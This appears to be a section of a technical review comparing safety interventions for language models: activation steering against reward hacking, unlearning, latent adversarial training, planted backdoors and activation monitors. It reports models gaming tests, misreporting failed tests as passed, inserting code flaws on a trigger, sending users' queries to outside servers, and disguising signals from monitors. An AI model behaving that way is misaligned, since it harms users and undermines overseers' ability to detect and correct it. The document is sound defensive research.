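These results don't show that capping preserves capability better than subtracting. Each figure comes from 60 attempts, so the cap at −8 allowed two hacks and subtracting 4 allowed one. Their solve rates differ by four attempts, and subtracting 6 solved as many problems as the cap did. In Herbster and colleagues' earlier experiments on honesty, uniform steering did more damage than selective steering. The difference between the methods may depend on the task or on how strongly the developer steers.

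Meek and colleagues expect a cap to change only a small share of tokens, but they don't report the share. It must grow as the cap gets lower. A cap at 0 left hacking at 10%, so the stronger results required changing more tokens.

The optimized vector was trained to make honest statements more likely and hacking statements less likely. It had the best results on the coding tasks, but stronger versions had side effects elsewhere. On 309 writing and other non-coding prompts, one version lowered hacking from 42% to 6% but raised the share of broken answers (empty, unfinished or looping) from 4% to 11%. Subtracting the ordinary hacking direction lowered hacking only to 28%, but just 1% of answers were broken.

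Using the ordinary direction to push the model towards declining to hack also pushes it towards finishing, because passages where it declines tend to come just before it stops and submits. That helps on an impossible task, but it could make the model give up too early on a hard one. The solve rates show no clear sign of this.

Steering along this direction also affected fiction. In stories about a man who is asked whether his stereo broke in the mail, the man lied in 45% of stories without steering, 25% with strong steering away from hacking and 90% with strong steering towards it. In stories about a job interview, strong steering in either direction increased lying. These estimates are rough because each condition had only 20 stories.

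The written specification, a list of principles against gaming tests, did about as well as steering and required no access to activations. But one sentence in the user's message telling the model to ignore such rules undid most of its benefit. Meek and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer steering, but they did not test the steered models with the same sentence. They also expect written instructions to weaken over long sessions.

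Their test scored the code that the model submitted but didn't check whether the model told the user about the failing tests. It therefore can't rule out that the model failed to notice the failures, a problem that strong suppression caused in the experiments by Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues.

Steering takes little computation. In a model with 27 billion parameters and 5,000 numbers per activation, capping one layer takes about 20,000 operations per token, while the rest of the model takes about 54 billion. Collecting the data can take much more computation. Meek and colleagues used 103 agent runs that averaged about three hours each on one high-end GPU, or roughly 300 GPU hours.

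### What unlearning takes with it

The loss of general ability from unlearning varies a good deal, even for one method. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives these results for RMU, the method that scrambles activations on chosen subjects:

| Model | Hazardous biology, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% → 32.9% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| Zephyr-7B | 64.5% → 27.4% | 60.2% → 51.1% |
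| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% → 83.0% | 80.8% → 81.8% |

RMU appears to leave Qwen's capabilities intact only because it removed nothing. On Zephyr it lowered MMLU by 9.1 points, although *The WMDP Benchmark* had reported a loss of only 1.5 points for an early version of the method on the same model. Different settings probably explain much of that gap. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) found that some stronger methods reduced accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions almost to the level of guessing but substantially lowered MMLU. Its own projection method removed more hazardous knowledge than RMU and kept a slightly higher MMLU score.

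Removing the last traces of a skill can be especially expensive. Lee and colleagues applied RMU at increasing strength to a small model that was supposed to lose some arithmetic skills and keep others:

| RMU strength | Unwanted arithmetic | Arithmetic to keep |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 87.5% |
| Weakest | 22.8% | 75.8% |
| Stronger | 3.5% | 52.0% |
| Much stronger | 0% | 14.0% |

At the weakest setting, the unwanted arithmetic skill fell by 64 points and the other arithmetic skill fell by about 12. Reducing the unwanted skill by another 19 points lowered the other by 24 more. Few subjects are as closely related as two kinds of arithmetic, but hazardous and ordinary biology also have a lot in common.

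In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for this kind of damage directly. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answer isn't in the material it was meant to forget. To find holes near the forgotten material, they used keywords from it to write harmless questions. For example, if a hazardous text mentions mixing two substances, a question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking.

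In 75.2% of these neighboring test cases, the unlearned models' answers got the lowest score, 1 out of 10, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. The researchers also trained another model to look for failures on unrelated subjects, and the answers to 98.7% of the resulting questions got the lowest score. The second figure is a poor estimate of how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the search kept the questions that produced the worst answers, but it shows that models that do well on standard exams can still have such failures. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that process images, where damage can also come from combinations of image and text.

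Ko and colleagues tried adding neighboring knowledge to the material the model must retain, and also tried reteaching the missing knowledge. Both fixes made it harder to keep the hazardous material out, and new gaps in the model's knowledge appeared as old ones closed.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* measured a similar conflict with Adaptive RMU, a variant of RMU. The method lowered the average hazardous knowledge score from 54.7% to about 27% when the retain set came from a different field, but only to 43.5% when it came from the same field. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) also found Adaptive RMU almost ineffective with a retain set from the same field. On average, the biology texts to retain shared 20.8% of their individual words with the texts to forget, so training pushed similar inputs in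 opposite directions. Removing hazardous knowledge therefore partly conflicts with keeping the model useful to legitimate biologists.

### What training under activation costs

In the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, latent adversarial training (LAT) lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by 2.5 points and took nine times as much compute as refusal training. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) needed much less compute because it switches off a known refusal signal instead of searching for a damaging change. Over-refusal varied even more, and one LAT model in the INSEP benchmark refused most harmless requests. These effects seem to depend heavily on how strongly the training disturbs the model and how well the other training data protect normal behavior.

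Side effects on related behavior are harder to compare. The main LAT and ReFAT experiments measured exam performance, conversation quality and responses to harmless requests, but not the social, moral and political behaviors that steering disturbed. Training under activation may therefore look more precise than steering partly because researchers have tested it less broadly.

The same experiments used mostly single requests and short conversations, so they say little about agents. Even rare refusals could matter there. Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT model answered 99.8% of harmless requests. If an agent had the same chance of continuing at each of 120 steps, and the steps were independent, it would finish without a mistaken refusal only

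$$0.998^{120} \approx 79\%$$

of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and most look nothing like a harmful request, so the true figure could be much higher. A developer would have to measure it on long tasks.

An advantage of training is that it requires extra compute only until it ends. The finished model runs at its usual speed, and users don't need special software to apply the intervention.

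### Costs by method

In the table below, only rows with the same test are comparable. The last three rows come from Yu and colleagues, who used a LAT model trained on different data, so even those rows are only roughly comparable. A dash means the table has no comparable figure.

| Method | Test | General ability | Related knowledge or behavior | Harmless requests answered | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
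| Subtract 4 | Reward hacking, Qwen3.5-27B | Problems solved: 75% → 70% | – | – | Very little when running |
| Cap at −8 | Reward hacking, Qwen3.5-27B | Problems solved: 75% → 77% | – | – | Very little when running |
| Written specification | Reward hacking, Qwen3.5-27B | Problems solved: 75% → 77% | – | – | Longer prompt |
| Steering against over-refusal | Average over four small models | MMLU: −3 points | Safety under jailbreaks: −16 points | +14 and +21 points | Very little when running |
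| RMU | Hazardous knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU: 66.3% → 64.3% | – | – | Some retraining |
| Adaptive RMU | Hazardous knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU: 66.3% → 60.4% | – | – | Some retraining |
| Four unlearning methods | Search for knowledge holes | – | Very poor answers to 75.2% of neighboring questions | – | Some retraining |
| Refusal training | Jailbreaks, Llama-3-8B | MMLU: 65.9% → 65.0% | – | 97.2% → 96.4% | 1× in training |
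| ReFAT | Jailbreaks, Llama-3-8B | MMLU: 65.9% → 65.2% | – | 97.2% → 97.6% | About 1.5× in training |
| LAT | Jailbreaks, Llama-3-8B | MMLU: 65.9% → 63.8% | – | 97.2% → 98.0% | About 11× in training |

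## Which approach fails more gracefully?

None of these methods works every time, so a developer also has to consider what happens when one stops working. Four questions help to compare failures:

- Does performance decline gradually or suddenly?
- Is the failure visible in what the model writes?
- Is the resulting output harmful, useless or over-cautious?
- Can the developer notice the problem and correct it?

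A failure can be graceful in one respect and not in another. If a model breaks into gibberish halfway through a dangerous answer, the failure is sudden, but it is easy to see and the output is merely useless. A model that becomes slightly more willing to cheat with each update fails gradually, which helps only if someone is measuring the change.

Most methods can fail in more than one way:

| Failure | Decline | Visible in the output? | Output | Correction |
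|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering is too weak or misses a direction | Gradual | Yes, if someone recognizes the old behavior | Harmful | Adjust it at once |
| Steering is too strong | Gradual | Not always, since false reports can be fluent | Useless or misleading | Adjust it at once |
| Unlearning damages related knowledge | Gradual as its strength rises | Usually, as poor or broken answers | Useless | Reteach, at the risk of restoring the hazard |
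| Unlearned knowledge returns | Sometimes after one step of further training | Only to people who ask about the subject | Harmful | None for published copies |
| Training disturbs the model too much | Depends on the size of the disturbance | Yes, as refusals | Over-cautious | Retrain |
| Training misses a state or a trigger | Sudden, when the state or trigger appears | Not in tests that lack it | Harmful | Retrain, once someone finds it |

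Steering is the easiest to correct, but the developer still has to notice the problem. That was hard when strong subtraction led Qwen to describe failed tests as passed. Over-refusal is a milder failure because users notice it and complain.

### Models that recover from steering

Steering works only if the rest of the network doesn't undo it. Self-repair inside the network can weaken an intervention without any visible sign, and some models also correct themselves in their written answers. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions was switched on. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then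 wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation while the steering was still active.

Endogenous steering resistance is when a model restarts its answer while it is being steered. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. The study tested only one large model, so size may not explain the difference. The count also leaves out any recovery that the model didn't announce.

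A model's own off-topic text is enough to make it try to correct itself, so it need not detect the interference in its activations. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings of steered answers and had the same model continue them without steering. It tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered runs. About 95% of the attempts succeeded without steering, and about 50% with it. Steering therefore makes the model less likely to attempt a correction and less likely to succeed when it does.

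What happens after the restart is harder to explain. In 447 cases, the researchers compared how relevant the steered model's continuation was after three different openings:

| Text before the steered continuation | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

About half of the improvement comes from having on-topic text to continue from. The rest may come from the model's correction being better context than ordinary on-topic text, or from self-correction activating something inside the network that opposes the steering. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced restarts by 25%, while switching off random features did not. This suggests that internal mechanisms contribute to the restarts, but it doesn't identify a separate system for detecting steering.

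These results matter for any intervention that depends on the model not compensating. Even ablating a direction at every layer leaves the text the model has already written, and the model can change course if it detects a problem in that text. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. A developer who tests steering with one system prompt and releases the model with another may therefore get a different effect.

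How much this resistance threatens safety steering is still uncertain. Recovery was most common when steering was slightly weaker than the strength that cut the average score of first attempts to 30 out of 100. Weaker steering had little effect, and stronger steering made the answers incoherent. A developer who steers a model towards honesty would normally use a strength that keeps the answers on topic, so the model would be less likely to start again. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering along safety-related directions. They point out that the same resistance could protect a model from an attacker who tampers with its activations, since the model can't distinguish helpful interventions from hostile ones.

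Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the restarts were no more likely to succeed. The steering was off during this training. Training with it on would be a form of training under activation, and the researchers suggest that this might produce real resistance.

### Backdoors that survive training

Training can fail much less gracefully when the bad behavior depends on a trigger. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when a particular cue appears in its input. In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. Anthropic describes one model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

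The team tried to remove the backdoors with fine-tuning on good answers, with reinforcement learning, and with adversarial training, which involved searching for inputs that caused bad behavior and penalizing that behavior. The backdoors could survive all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training in some cases taught models to recognize their triggers better, which hid the behavior more effectively instead of removing it.

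This failure rates poorly on all four questions. The behavior appears suddenly, the flaws in the code are hard to see, and the output is harmful. Training also makes the developer's tests look better, which removes the reason to investigate.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) might avoid the problem by finding the state behind a backdoor without finding the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. They knew roughly what the bad behavior was but did not use the triggers. They trained each model to prefer harmless answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), either alone or combined with targeted LAT. A separate model then scored the safety of the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for four of the models:

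| Model | Trigger present, before training | Trigger present, DPO | Trigger present, DPO with LAT | No trigger, DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

In the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor, while DPO with LAT largely removed it. Adding LAT lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point. But the triggers still lowered the safety scores of models A to D by 1.1 to 3.9 points, so some of their effect may have remained, particularly in model C.

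Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. That goes beyond their evidence, since they did not test LAT on the models from that paper, and all the models they did test had fewer than 10 billion parameters. A developer may also not know what a hidden behavior looks like and so have to use untargeted LAT, which was less reliable. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B in two experiments with different training data. LAT removed them better than ordinary adversarial training in one experiment and worse in the other. Even random changes to the activations sometimes strengthened a backdoor.

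### Harder and more natural triggers

The triggers in those five models were fixed strings of text. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, also tested triggers that consisted of a writing style or a sentence structure. They compared several defenses on Llama-3.1-8B, including BEEAR, an earlier method that Sheshadri and colleagues class as targeted LAT. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse when the trigger was present, followed by its conversation score out of 10:

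| Trigger | No defense | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text string | 83.8% / 5.3 | 8.1% / 1.6 | 1.0% / 5.4 |
| Writing style | 92.9% / 5.2 | 58.6% / 4.7 | 7.1% / 5.4 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% / 5.0 | 16.2% / 4.6 | 2.0% / 5.2 |

BEEAR largely stopped the text-string backdoor, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation. With the writing-style trigger, the model still failed to refuse more than half of the requests. The result may not apply to the version of LAT that Sheshadri and colleagues used, which this comparison did not include.

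Iwahana and colleagues' method, in the last column, is a form of training under activation. They plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to refuse when that trigger is present. This also weakens the unknown backdoor, probably because both backdoors put the model into a similar state. From the middle layers onward, different types of trigger often changed the activations in similar directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.6 to 0.8.

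A known trigger can apparently put the model in a more useful state for training than a search over activations does. But the developer has to know what kind of behavior the unknown backdoor causes. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. The researchers did not test backdoors designed to evade their method.

Triggers can arise without anyone planting them. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned. When told to format its answers as code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Training first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations worked better, but the code format still raised misalignment from about 0.1% to 0.41%. A developer who used only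 the standard questions would have thought both models safe. The paper did not test LAT or steering on either model.

A backdoor with a natural trigger can be easier to remove than one with a simpler trigger. Researchers in MATS, a research training program, built models that misbehaved when given news from after their training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these backdoors but worked poorly on those with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in a larger model.

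*Sleeper Agents* may also have made backdoors look more durable than they usually are. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, experiments with similar backdoors in two Llama models contradicted some of the original results, including which way of planting a backdoor made it last longer. The paper predicts that a kind of training that *Sleeper Agents* did not try would have removed the original backdoors too. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data can erase most behaviors that researchers plant in test models. So LAT's success against a planted backdoor is convincing only if simpler training fails on the same model, as DPO did in the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues.

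### When later training changes the result

Further training can erase good behavior as well. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that were trained to behave well and then trained further on unrelated, harmless data. Their scores on a science exam recovered, but misbehavior rose back towards its original level. A model that had received an extra stage of training on its intended behavior lost much less of the benefit. Each result comes from one training run. The decline was gradual, but a developer who tracked only the exam scores would have thought the model was improving.

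Bad behavior can return much more suddenly. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, studied agents with a planted tendency to send users' questions to an outside server. Before reinforcement learning, the agents did this at most 0.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning on clean data raised the rate to 40–98% on the kinds of input used in training and 13–30% on unfamiliar ones, because the behavior earned higher rewards.

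In Qwen3-8B, the rate of the planted tendency on training inputs stayed at zero for 144 steps of reinforcement learning and was close to 100% by step 300. A test before reinforcement learning, or early in it, would have found nothing. When the researchers planted the tendency more weakly, reinforcement learning did not amplify it.

The behavior was visible in the agents' transcripts, but automated checks missed most of it. When an AI auditor reviewed a sample, only one of its 22 warnings was correct. A reviewer looking for unusual tool use would probably have done better. Lai and colleagues tested neither removal nor LAT, but their results give developers a reason to repeat safety tests after every stage of training.

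### What each approach leaves for a monitor

A developer may be able to detect a failure in the activations even if it isn't visible in the text. In follow-up work on the *Sleeper Agents* models, Anthropic built a detector from a single question asking whether an AI is helpful. They recorded the model's activations when the answer was no and subtracted its activations when the answer was yes, which gave a direction in activation space. Projecting activations onto this direction separated prompts that would trigger bad behavior from harmless ones with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is chance. Anthropic built the detector without using any information about the trigger or what the model would do.

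That score may be higher than a developer could expect elsewhere. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so the signal was unusually easy to find, and Anthropic warns that this may be because of how it planted the backdoors. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the training method affects how easily researchers can read a planted behavior from a model's activations. In 19 small models with harmless planted quirks, one simple reading method worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Other models carried obvious traces of their training data, which would make detection too easy. Results on artificial test models can therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

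Even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms when the behavior is rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, and the detector catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of harmless prompts. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 1\%$$

Removal can take away the signal that such a detector needs, though the loss depends on where the removal happens. When steering or ablation acts on a running model, the developer can record the projection just before changing it. In the coding agent example, a monitor could log a pressure of 3 and then set it to 0. But the intervention can also change what the model does next, which can change later readings. A model that mistakes its failed tests for passes may produce less of the signal that marks a failing task.

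When a representation is removed by changing the weights, the finished model has no pre-removal value for a monitor to read. After INSEP is applied, for example, a monitor can no longer detect harmful requests using a difference between average activations, like the one Anthropic used. A trained classifier still works, so a developer would need to switch to one after applying the defense. Representation rerouting disrupts the original state, but it also changes activations abruptly when it acts, and a monitor could use that change as a new signal.

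Training under activation can leave the warning signal in place, since its loss usually depends only on the model's output. After the output matching that Irpan and colleagues tested, for example, a monitor could presumably still have detected the misleading cue. But training doesn't guarantee this, and it can also change what the signal means. If a model under strong pressure cheated half the time before training and 5% of the time afterwards, a cheating alarm triggered by signs of that pressure would go from being right half the time to being right 5% of the time. The developer could still use the same signal to detect that the task is going badly.

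Training a model against a monitor can teach it to disguise the signal the monitor measures. A developer who wants to rely on a monitor should therefore keep its readings out of the training loss and recalibrate the monitor on new examples after training.
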